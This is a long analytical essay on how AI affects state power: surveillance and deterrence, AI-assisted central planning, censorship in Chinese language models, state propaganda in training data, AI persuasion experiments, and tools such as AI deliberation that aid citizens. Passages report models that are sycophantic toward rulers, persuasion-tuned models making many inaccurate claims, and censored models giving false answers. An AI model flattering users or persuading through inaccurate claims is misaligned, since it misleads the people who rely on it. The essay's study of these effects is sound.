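China's health codes were a much larger experiment in automated control than facial recognition. During the pandemic, a phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and a red one could stop someone from travelling or even leaving home. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* recounts how officials in Henan province reportedly misused the codes in 2022. Several rural banks had frozen their customers' accounts, and when depositors tried to travel to protest, their codes turned red. The officials already knew who the depositors were, so they did not need to predict anything. Depositors still held a large protest that July.

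In November 2022, protests against lockdowns spread to many Chinese cities. People held up blank sheets of paper, so censors had no forbidden words to find. On 7 December the government abandoned most of its restrictions, while police detained or pressured some protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "threshold whiplash" because the state set its threshold so low that it caught too many innocent people, and then had to raise it abruptly.

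That explains part of the anger, since the codes confined some people by mistake. But people were also angry about lockdowns when their codes were correct, and the economy was suffering. The app checked for exposure to a virus, not disloyalty, so the episode is weak evidence about whether AI can find dissidents. It is better evidence that surveillance could not stop a protest that many people wanted to join, although it helped the police find some of the protesters afterwards.

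After mass protests began in 2022 over Iran's law requiring women to cover their hair, the government installed AI-driven street cameras to identify women who broke it. Here too, the main difficulty was enforcement rather than detection, because so many women went out without a headscarf that the state could not punish them all. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that millions of people protested across all 31 provinces in January 2026, that the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

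In a mass uprising, the base rate problem disappears, but surveillance flags more people than any police force can arrest. If 100,000 people in a city of a million have joined a protest, a test that is 99 per cent accurate will flag about 99,000 of them and 9,000 others, so 92 per cent of the 108,000 flags will be right.

Surveillance has worked better against small numbers of people the police already know. The Moscow metro introduced a facial recognition system called Sfera as a convenient way to pay. Sania and colleagues cite reports that by 2022 it had led police to detain 141 people for protesting. Many past protesters also said that police had arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any protest had begun. If police can detain a few hundred experienced organisers at the right moment, they may prevent a large protest from forming.

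China and Iran are also a biased sample, because uprisings that surveillance failed to prevent are widely known, while those it did prevent leave very little trace. These cases show that AI surveillance, as it was when those protests began, can fail, but not how often it succeeds.

### Deterrence

Surveillance can deter people without catching anyone, if they believe they will be caught. Anastasopoulos and Lian compare this to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard might be watching any inmate at any time. They call it a bluff when a government encourages people to think its AI is better than it is. Someone who believes that protesting carries a 40 per cent chance of losing their job will probably stay at home, even if the real chance is 2 per cent.

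Carrozza and colleagues expect the bluff to fail once people see the system make mistakes, citing research in which people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after watching it err. They add that visible surveillance and censorship can reduce trust in the government, and that people who trust it less are more likely to protest. Frightened people also hide their discontent, and the ruler may mistake their silence for support.

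But mistakes need not weaken deterrence much, because deterrence depends on how much joining an opposition group raises a person's chance of being punished. In the example of a million people, a single test flags 99 per cent of real threats and 1 per cent of everyone else. Nearly all the people on the list are innocent, yet joining the opposition still raises a person's chance of being on it from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. A ruler who is prepared to punish all 10,000 people on the list can therefore deter opposition very effectively. The ruler is again limited by how many people the state can punish, and by how the families of 10,000 innocent people respond.

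Deterrence is also weaker in a crowd. If the police can punish 1,000 people, each protester's risk of punishment is 50 per cent in a crowd of 2,000 but 1 per cent in a crowd of 100,000. People therefore need to know whether others will come, and a government that can keep the first few hundred at home may prevent the rest from learning how many would have joined them.

### Surveillance in democracies

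Democracies use many of the same tools. Sania and colleagues compared six systems in six countries and found that features which help authoritarian practices, such as pooling data from many sources and weak checks on users, did not vary with the type of government. In the United States, Flock Safety's cameras read number plates in more than 6,000 cities. Businesses, residents' associations and police forces use them. Officers must record why they search the data, but investigations found that they often gave reasons too vague for an auditor to check. Some local users have shared data informally with federal agencies, which allowed the agencies to get around state laws.

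No single ruler controls this network. Sania and colleagues argue that it is harder to supervise or dismantle than Moscow's because nobody is responsible for the whole of it. A government that wanted to use it against protesters would have to gain access to thousands of separate databases. That was once a serious obstacle, but AI has made this kind of work easier.

In Britain, 13 police forces use vans with live facial recognition to look for suspects in public places. Independent auditors found that officers had wide discretion to decide when using the vans was proportionate. Comparing faces with a list of wanted people is much more reliable than predicting who will become dangerous, but most alerts can still be false if few of the people scanned are wanted. If a system wrongly matches one passer-by in a thousand, and 100,000 people pass a van, ten of them wanted, it will flag about a hundred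 innocent people and at most ten wanted ones.

Amsterdam built an AI system to find welfare fraud, tested it in a pilot and published the results. The system was more likely to wrongly flag people who weren't Dutch citizens, and the city abandoned it. Of the six systems, it was the one the public knew most about and the only one that officials formally dismantled because of what audits had found.

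Carrozza and colleagues think the danger is greatest in countries that are neither established democracies nor established autocracies. China spent decades building neighbourhood committees, local police stations and networks of informers before it added AI. Governments without such organisations can now buy surveillance as a finished package, and Carrozza and colleagues list Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia among those interested. The software can't replace everything that China's local officials do, but it may be enough for an elected leader who wants to track a few hundred journalists, lawyers and opposition organisers, and the next government would inherit the equipment.

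## What the government knows and what citizens are told

A ruler can use surveillance to learn where people go and whom they meet. To govern, a ruler also needs to know what farms and factories can produce, whether officials' reports are true, and what people would do if they were less afraid. Much of this knowledge is held by people who can't or won't share it. AI could help a ruler obtain it, and could also change what those people believe.

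### Why planners leave decisions to others

*The Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), gives the classic explanation of why governments cannot simply collect the knowledge they need. Hayek granted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but an economy also depends on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are sailing half empty. He argued that statistics can't convey this knowledge because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters for a decision. A planner therefore has to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

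Prices let people coordinate their decisions. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it. They would do the same if somebody found a profitable new use for tin, and they don't need to know which happened. Hayek thought it just conceivable that a single mind with all the information could reach the same result, but nobody has it all.

Some of the knowledge that central planners would need doesn't exist until people trade. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, which draws on Hayek's later work, gives the example of the Walkman. Sony's research in the 1970s found no demand for a portable tape player that could not record. Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, launched one anyway in 1979. People wanted it partly because they had seen it, so no earlier survey could have discovered the demand.

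Hayek was writing about efficiency, but his argument also helps explain why people have some power over rulers. A ruler who needs what shippers and farmers know has to let them make decisions, and becomes poorer if he stops them.

### Computing, collecting and lying

A government that wanted to use AI to plan an economy would have to compute the plan, collect the knowledge that goes into it, and get people to report truthfully. AI helps much more with some of these than with others.

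The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated how long the computing would take. He considered linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when outputs rise in proportion to inputs. With n quantities to decide, m constraints and a permitted error of ε, the number of steps grows in proportion to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could plan 12 million quantities in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With a thousand locations, there are 12 billion quantities to plan. If the constraints grow in proportion to the quantities, a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long (1,000 to the power 3.5),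 so the same computer would need about a thousand years.

That estimate of a thousand years is out of date, because a computer a thousand times faster would need only a year, and a large AI data centre in 2026 is far more than a thousand times as powerful as a desktop machine of 2012, though it is hard to divide such a calculation among many processors. Fixed costs are harder to deal with. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much half empty as full, so costs don't rise in proportion to passengers, and Shalizi points out that no general-purpose method solves large problems of this kind. Somebody also has to tell the computer how many bedsheets are worth giving up for one more lab coat. Still, a government could settle for a decent plan instead of one provably close to the best, so computing power is probably the obstacle that AI weakens most.

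The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI also makes the knowledge easier to collect. They model a headquarters and its local managers, for example a chain of cafés. If a manager can't pass on what she knows about local tastes, the business does best when she owns the ovens too, because headquarters could do little with them alone and she has more reason to study her customers. AI changes this by turning her knowledge into data that headquarters can copy. It also lets headquarters take in information about many more cafés at once. If there are N managers and headquarters can handle K of them, central ownership is certain to do better when

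λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here λ is the factor by which a manager's effort gains value when headquarters coordinates her café with the others, and α is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that she could obtain without headquarters. Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can handle only 20 cafés, λ has to be about 6 before central ownership is sure to be the better arrangement. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, λ only has to be about 1.2.

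Their evidence comes from companies that centralised before modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to instruct each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has risen from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. But these companies had two advantages that a government planning a whole economy would lack: they bought flour and hired staff at market prices, and their customers could go elsewhere when headquarters got something wrong.

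Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also move the other way. A café chain's headquarters knows a lot about marketing and supply, and a manager who could get this knowledge from AI might leave and open her own café. Goldfarb also has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about command economies from a model of firms. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions will stay local, because people may keep an advantage in rare cases or the law may require human judgement, but they expect such cases to become a smaller share of the economy. Which way knowledge moves will depend largely on who has the best AI. Daron Acemoglu, in Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work?*, doubts that markets will keep information dispersed when AI development is led by companies whose business is centralising it.

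Cosmos Institute doubts that AI can capture this kind of knowledge. Its example is a bank manager who senses from a borrower's posture and rhythm of speech that something is wrong. A model could learn from recordings, but deciding what to record takes the judgement the model is supposed to replace. This seems too pessimistic, because philosophers once used driving as an example of a skill that nobody could put into words, and cars now drive themselves, as Cosmos Institute concedes. The Walkman is a better argument, because data from 1978 couldn't have shown a demand that didn't exist yet. A state could let AI launch thousands of products to see what people buy, but it would then be running something close to a market.

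Even if central planning remains a bad idea, better information could let a ruler interfere in a market economy much more precisely. Software that estimates what each business earns, whom it employs and which permits it depends on would let the ruler tax it more accurately, or ruin it if its owner funds the opposition.

AI helps governments least when people lie to them. Planners depend on managers to report what their factories can do, and a manager who admits to spare capacity gets a higher target. Shalizi says there is no good mathematical way to deal with this incentive to lie. Governments can use cameras and satellites to check some reports, such as how much wheat is standing in a field, but not to find out what a farmer thinks of the government.

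### What fear hides from rulers

Autocrats want to stop people organising against them and to know what people think, but people who fear punishment hide their discontent. The political scientist Henry Farrell says in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) that this is why such governments set up petition systems and run opinion polls that only officials may read. Crises can still surprise them, as in East Germany in 1989.

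Officials hide things too. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression makes a ruler safer for now but gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore chooses loyal advisers over competent ones, which makes bad decisions more likely. More repression follows, and a calculating ruler ends up knowing very little.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that AI would help dictators by letting a government make use of all the information it gathered in one place. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues nearly the opposite. If officials falsify figures and citizens hide their opinions, AI learns from false data. Its errors then shape policy, which shapes the next round of data, and a dictatorship has few journalists or opposition parties to point out the mistake. The ruler becomes more confident and less well informed. Farrell later described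 these as claims about what was plausible, and said nobody should have staked their life on them.

*The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, by the political scientist Eddie Yang, tested part of this argument. As Farrell describes it, Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a Chinese social media company's model for detecting politically sensitive content. Censorship AI became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises, when people start to say things they had previously kept to themselves. Adding more censored posts to the training data barely improved accuracy, but adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly, so Chinese censors benefit from free speech abroad.

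Yang's result is good evidence that fear damages the data. It is weaker evidence for a spiral of delusion, because Yang measured how well software recognises forbidden posts, not whether leaders made worse decisions. The result may also apply less to current language models. The system Yang tested had to learn from examples what counts as sensitive, whereas a model trained on much of the world's text can often interpret unfamiliar jokes and code words.

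Rulers may also find data less distorted by fear. People are more careful in a public post than in a search box, and many now tell AI systems about their debts, health and bosses. A government that could read those conversations would learn a lot, at least until people realised and stopped. Governments could also run anonymous polls, if people believed they were anonymous.

A ruler who replaces loyal but incompetent subordinates with AI advisers, hoping for competence without the risk of a coup, may still be told what he wants to hear. Models can be sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with whoever is using them. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to training in which people reward answers that echo their own opinions. Developers have worked on the problem, and a ruler who wanted the truth could ask for a model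 that contradicts him. But a ruler who punishes people for bringing bad news is unlikely to ask for one, and his staff are unlikely to suggest it.

### AI censorship in China

China has the best-documented system of AI censorship. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, by the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026), describes how discussion of the exchange surged on Chinese networks before censors suppressed it. One user of the messaging app WeChat sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality. The message showed on the sender's computer but vanished from his phone, and the colleague never received it. The censorship was probably automated, since a joke between two people would hardly be worth a human censor's time.

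People still make many censorship decisions. Software scans posts and messages first, then human reviewers judge the ambiguous ones, because users keep inventing puns and code words. Law hopes that people will keep inventing them faster than AI can learn them. He advises Chinese people on foreign platforms to write plainly, so that censors can't collect their code words as training data. He also says it is unclear whether AI has made domestic security cheaper. Taiwanese researchers estimated that China spent about 1.33 trillion yuan on domestic security in 2019, more than its official military budget.

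Chinese companies also sell this technology abroad. Leaked documents analysed by the group InterSecLab describe exported systems in which AI flags suspicious users or internet traffic and human analysts decide how to respond.

Since 2023, China has required AI companies to censor their own models. Providers of AI services open to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. By November 2025, 611 AI services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*. A campaign by the regulator from April to July 2025 made companies tighten their filters and select training data more strictly.

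Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, asking each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 3 per cent of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

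These rates would be lower for ordinary political questions, because Pan and Xu mostly chose topics that China was known to censor. They also warn that their study cannot show that regulation caused the refusals. But the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering questions. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one of them released before the 2023 rules took effect.

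A user who gets a refusal can at least see that something is missing, but someone who had never heard of Liu Xiaobo would have no reason to check a confident false answer about him.

### State media in foreign models

A government can influence AI models that it does not regulate. Companies train models on text from the internet, including a great deal that states publish for free. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of this process, five of them about China.

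Researchers searched CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for passages matching articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language part, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, 3 to 24 per cent matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of them. Commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from state media, which suggests that their training data included such material.

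Waight and colleagues tested whether scripted news from the state changes a model's answers by further training Llama 2, which had originally been trained on little Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the model trained on scripted news answered that it is not and cited the "people's democracy". Large commercial models are trained on far more Chinese text, so the same articles would probably change their answers much less.

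Commercial models nevertheless showed the expected pattern. GPT-3.5 gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language, models questioned in that language also gave more favourable answers about governments that control the media more tightly. This last finding is a correlation, and Waight and colleagues say that none of their studies is decisive alone. Together, the studies make a strong case that propaganda gets into foreign models, probably without anyone planning it. Governments that now know this have a reason to put propaganda there deliberately.

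The same process could mislead the government itself. An official who asked a Chinese-language model how people regard the party might receive an answer that the party's own publicity department had helped shape. Farrell and colleagues predicted this kind of loop, but nobody has documented a government basing a decision on such an answer.

### How much AI can change minds

Early experiments on AI persuasion found modest effects. Summerfield and colleagues reviewed trials up to 2024 and reported that messages written by GPT-3 raised Americans' support for policies such as a smoking ban by about 2 to 4 per cent. AI's messages were more persuasive than people's in some studies but not in others. Tailoring messages to the individual, which many people feared most, made no significant difference in any of the three trials that tested it. Conversations seemed more effective. Three rounds of discussion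 with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by up to 20 per cent, and the effect could last two months.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. The most persuasive set-up moved people by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. A month after conversations with ordinary models, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

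Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27 per cent more so. Personalising the arguments added less than a percentage point. Models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate. In the most persuasive set-up, nearly 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate. This should worry democracies more than personalisation does, because a government can train a persuasive but inaccurate model without personal data.

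Attitudes to candidates were harder to move in the United States than in Canada and Poland. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposition voters were around 10 points. The difference fits the idea that persuasion works less well on people who already know a lot, since Americans had heard about both candidates for months, but the three elections also differed in other ways.

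These are large effects by the standards of political advertising, but the participants had agreed to take part and were paid for their attention. A government has to get people to listen first. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people were exposed to them, but judged ordinary campaigning much easier to scale up.

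The size of the audience can matter more than the quality of the argument. Suppose a conversation shifts people's opinions by 10 points and 40 per cent of that shift lasts a month. If one person in twenty agrees to talk to the government's chatbot, average opinion a month later has shifted by 0.2 points, assuming nobody hears a reply from the other side. That could decide a very close election, but it is far from control over public opinion. If four people in five use an assistant that the government controls, the shift is 3.2 points, and the government can try again every day. Nobody has measured whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or people would learn to ignore them.

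### Flooding the public with messages

Rozenshtein argues that a president could use AI to saturate public debate. The First Amendment stops the American government from restricting what people say, but the Supreme Court has held that the amendment does not restrict the government's own speech. The government may choose which monuments to put up in a park and which policies to praise. Rozenshtein finds nothing in these cases that limits how much the government may say, how often, or with what technology. Until now, the need for staff and money has limited the government's speech, but AI greatly reduces that constraint.

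In his example, a scandal breaks in 2027 and a presidential AI system responds with millions of messages. A parent in Ohio who worries about safety reads that the investigation threatens police funding, and the message includes invented local crime figures. A law student next door reads that the investigation is a partisan witch hunt. The system also persuades social media companies to show people less about the congressional hearings.

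Rozenshtein is right about volume, but other parts of the example would be on weaker legal ground, because the rule covers only what the government itself says. In 2024 the Supreme Court reaffirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing other people's speech, although friendly companies might do so without coercion. The president's opponents could also use AI to publish millions of messages. The more likely result is that people would stop believing much of what they read online. This would still help a president facing a scandal, because accurate reports would lose credibility along with false ones.

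Rozenshtein's example of a government already using such a system comes from documents that leaked in August 2025 from GoLaxy, a Chinese AI company. They describe software that monitors millions of posts a day and writes personalised replies designed to seem authentic and escape detection. According to Rozenshtein, the Chinese government has used the software against protest movements in Hong Kong and to influence elections in Taiwan. The documents are much better evidence of what GoLaxy built than of what it achieved. Rozenshtein gives no measurement of whether the replies changed anyone's mind, and people in Taiwan could also read their own free press.

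The persuasion experiments all took place in countries where participants could look up the other side's arguments afterwards. A ruler who controls the news, the search engine and the chatbot could prevent that. This control might make his persuasion more effective, or the persuasion might fail because people tend to discount a source they know is censored. No large experiment has tested this, and an autocratic government is unlikely to allow one and publish the results.

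A government could discourage protests by flooding its own networks with fake posts that express contentment. Even if the posts persuaded nobody that life was good, they could keep people at home by making them doubt that others would join a protest. But they would also make it harder for the government to learn what people really think.

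## How AI could strengthen citizens against the state

When a ministry stops someone's benefits, it has lawyers and accountants, while the person affected usually has only a letter they may not understand. AI makes expert help cheaper for both, but the citizen may gain more because they had much less of it to begin with. In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) builds on this idea to describe a hopeful scenario in which power shifts towards citizens if AI spreads knowledge cheaply and fairly equally.

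### Checking officials and contesting decisions

Page expects that people will use AI agents to check politicians' statements against the evidence and against what they have said before. Politicians might make fewer dubious claims if they expected to be checked within minutes.

So far, AI seems to inform people about as well as older tools do. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) found that 13 per cent of eligible British voters had used chatbots for election information. In trials with 2,858 people, researching a political topic with a chatbot improved the accuracy of people's beliefs almost exactly as much as using a search engine. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, this held even when the researchers told the chatbot to be persuasive. AI may help more with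 harder questions. Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly gave Californian voters either a chatbot that drew on the official guide to the November 2024 referendums or an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot improved voters' answers to in-depth questions and reduced their overconfidence.

Watchdogs can use AI to read records that nobody has time to read. In 2016, Brazilian activists launched Rosie, software that flags suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes the results. In California, the news organisation CalMatters collects politicians' speeches, votes and campaign contributions. According to *Four Ways AI Is Being Used to Strengthen Democracies Worldwide* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025), its AI searches these records for oddities, such as a changed vote that coincides with a large donation, and passes what it finds to reporters. Both projects depend on the state publishing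 the records, so a government could stop Rosie from working by no longer publishing expense claims.

Agents could also deal with officials directly. *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay by the political economist Andy Hall, describes AI delegates that would follow council meetings, submit paperwork and apply for benefits their owners never got round to claiming. Suppose an office refuses 100,000 claims a year, one in 50 of the refused applicants appeals, and each appeal takes an official five hours. Handling the appeals would take about five full-time staff. If AI help raised the appeal rate to one in five, it would take about 50. The office would then have a reason to make fewer bad refusals, though it could also use AI to reject the appeals.

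Few people seem to have used AI this way yet. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) classified 4.3 million conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content, broadly defined, in 3.9 per cent. In 65 per cent of the political messages people wanted information, and in 13 per cent they wanted help with writing. Just over 1 per cent involved mobilising others, party work, or help with agencies or the law. The conversations are not a representative sample, and most date from before AI agents could do much. Politics came up somewhat more often in unfree countries than in free ones (4.0 against 3.1 per cent). People there may be asking AI what they can't safely ask elsewhere, or those who can reach a foreign chatbot may be unusually political.

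AI could also make organising easier. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments that tested this with real British petitions. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI will make citizens' initiatives cheaper and more frequent by drafting the laws and helping to mobilise supporters, but could also weaken civil society and public trust. Petitions and letters get part of their force from the effort behind them, so a politician has much less reason to worry about 10,000 letters written by people's AI agents than about 10,000 that people wrote themselves.

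### Going to court without a lawyer

For two decades, people without lawyers brought about 11 per cent of US federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. In the 2025 fiscal year they brought 16.8 per cent, according to *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026). A detector found AI-written text in 1 per cent of sampled complaints from 2023 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. The increase is mostly in cases that need a clear account of what happened, such as civil rights complaints and foreclosures, with essentially none in patent and securities cases. Everybody gained access to the same models at once, so there is no comparison group, but Shah and Levy find the timing hard to explain without AI.

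It is much less clear that AI helps these people win. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) compared complaints that showed stylistic signs of AI drafting with others also filed without a lawyer. Courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of the first group and 53.6 per cent of the second, and the first group won no more often. AI may have raised the dismissal rate by letting people file weak cases they would otherwise have dropped, rather than by making complaints worse. Even if the success rate stayed the same, more people would win, because filings without a lawyer rose from 4,152 to 6,423 a quarter. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* mentions other research in which AI had little effect on outcomes, so the rate may have stayed about the same. But people without lawyers have long done worse in court than people with them, as Shah and Levy note.

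The pattern is also mixed in the cases that matter most for citizens' power over the state. In civil rights cases, which include suits against police and other officials, the share brought without a lawyer rose from 28 to 36 per cent. In Social Security and immigration cases, where the opponent is usually the federal government, the share fell by 2.3 and 3.7 percentage points respectively. The share may have fallen because lawyers filed more of those cases, but these figures show no sign of a surge in self-represented people challenging federal decisions on benefits or visas.

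More filings also slow courts down unless they can process cases faster. Shah and Levy found that cases without lawyers generated 158 per cent more docket entries (motions, responses and orders) in their first 180 days than before AI. Only Congress can create more federal judgeships to handle the extra work. Judges with more cases waiting take longer to stop an unlawful order, which hurts people with lawyers too.

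Brazil's courts have coped better, although Schneier and Sanders report that new cases grew by nearly 40 per cent in five years as lawyers adopted AI. The courts were already using AI to sort cases, transcribe hearings and prepare initial orders, and the supreme court's backlog fell in 2025 to its lowest level in 33 years. The federal government pays an estimated 2.5 to 3 per cent of GDP each year in cases it has lost, so lawsuits can seriously constrain the state where judges are independent and the treasury pays what they order.

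### Helping people agree

A government can ignore its citizens more easily when they disagree with each other about what they want. Elections include nearly everyone but involve little discussion, while citizens' assemblies involve careful discussion among very few people. The best-known attempt to use AI to combine wide participation with careful discussion is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

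The study had 5,734 participants in Britain, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). They worked in small groups, and each person wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model wrote a set of possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system combined the predictions as in a ranked-choice election. Participants then ranked the leading statements, criticised the winner and ranked a revised set. Each question took about 15 minutes.

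*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent of participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators. Groups also ended up less divided than they started. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) adds that the first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minorities extra weight. The main findings held in a demographically representative British sample.

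Fifty-six per cent is only a modest lead over human mediators. The machine's larger advantage is speed, since it takes seconds where a person takes several minutes. It could in principle serve very large groups, though the experiment did not test that. Participants still have to read, write and come back, as *Habermolt* (2026) points out, so human attention limits how far the method can grow. *Habermolt* proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but a government could dismiss the outcome as something no citizen had said. People may not want AI in the process at all. A separate experiment described in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* found them less willing to join a deliberation run by AI.

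*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, because Habermas did not think discussion should be steered towards agreement. A statement that everybody can accept may leave out the grievances some people have against their rulers.

Taiwan's government consulted citizens in this way and then changed the law. Deepfake advertisements for investment scams were spreading in 2024, and Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, did not want to respond with top-down censorship. The ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers. According to Participedia, a catalogue of public consultations, it received 1,760 valid responses, and 447 of the respondents took part in 44 online groups on 23 March. Tang says that AI only facilitated the discussions, and that participants had to persuade the others in their group before an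 idea could go further.

Support for forcing platforms to reveal how their algorithms work fell by 27.5 points after people discussed the drawbacks, while nearly nine in ten backed requiring platforms to detect and label AI-generated content. Within months, the government wrote these concerns into an anti-fraud law that made platforms responsible for fraudulent advertisements and required them to disclose deepfakes, according to *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Stanger, 2026).

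The link between the assembly's recommendation and the statute is unusually clear, but the ministry commissioned the assembly because it already wanted to act, and it might have proposed something similar anyway. Fewer than 1 per cent of the people who received a text message gave a valid response, and those who did were probably more interested in the subject than most. The case is also better evidence for assemblies than for AI, because human moderators could have done the same job as the AI at greater cost.

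Taiwan's government chose the topic of its consultation and could have ignored the public's answer. It used to support vTaiwan, an older project for consulting the public online, but volunteers now run it without direct government support, according to People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* similarly criticizes an OpenAI deliberation scheme for being non-binding and avoiding questions such as who gets the money. Consultation informs citizens and lets them express their views, but it gives them little power over a ruler who ignores them.

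### Parliaments, courts and auditors

Legislators have power that a consultation lacks. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 with an AI avatar that answered 8,600 questions from voters during a 17-day livestream. He came fifth of 56 candidates, won a seat in Japan's upper house the following year, and founded a party, Team Mirai. The party has used its public funding to build an app in which people comment on bills and AI organises the comments. It promises to base its questions in committee on those comments. In 2026 it won 11 of the 465 seats in the lower house, a surprising result for a new party, according to a HuffPost Korea interview, *일본 정당 팀미라이 대표 안노 타카히로* (조, 2026). Its members there can question ministers, but there are too few of them to block a law by themselves.

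Other legislatures use AI for their own work. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), also by Schneier and Sanders, mentions a model that the French government built to help parliament consider amendments. It also reports that a fifth of state legislative staff in the United States were using AI by the end of 2024. A legislator with a trustworthy drafting tool depends less on lobbyists for the wording of bills. But if members mainly use AI to turn their party leaders' positions into text, they give those leaders more power.

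Auditors could gain the most. Suppose a ministry makes a million payments a year, 20 of them corrupt. Auditors who examine 500 at random have about a 1 per cent chance of finding at least one corrupt payment. If AI reads all the payments and wrongly flags one honest payment in a thousand, the auditors have roughly 1,000 to check, probably including most of the corrupt ones. The base rate is as low as in the search for dissidents, but here a false alarm means an official spends an afternoon checking receipts, and nobody is imprisoned because of it.

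O'Keefe and colleagues nevertheless expect the executive to gain more than the other branches unless somebody intervenes. A president can adopt and direct an AI system alone, while hundreds of members of Congress have to agree first, and the executive has far more work that AI could do. They suggest deliberately speeding up the development of tools for courts and Congress. They ask whether AI could help members negotiate and draft bills quickly enough to respond to abuses, and whether it could audit the executive's systems without revealing secrets. They also ask whether the executive's own AI could send updates to congressional committees or comply automatically with subpoenas. If judges and legislators had expertise comparable to the executive's, they would have less reason to defer to its judgement.

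These are mostly research questions, and software would solve only part of the problem. An auditor can't examine payment records that a ministry refuses to hand over, and a congressional majority that supports the president may not want to find anything wrong.

### Who gets the best systems

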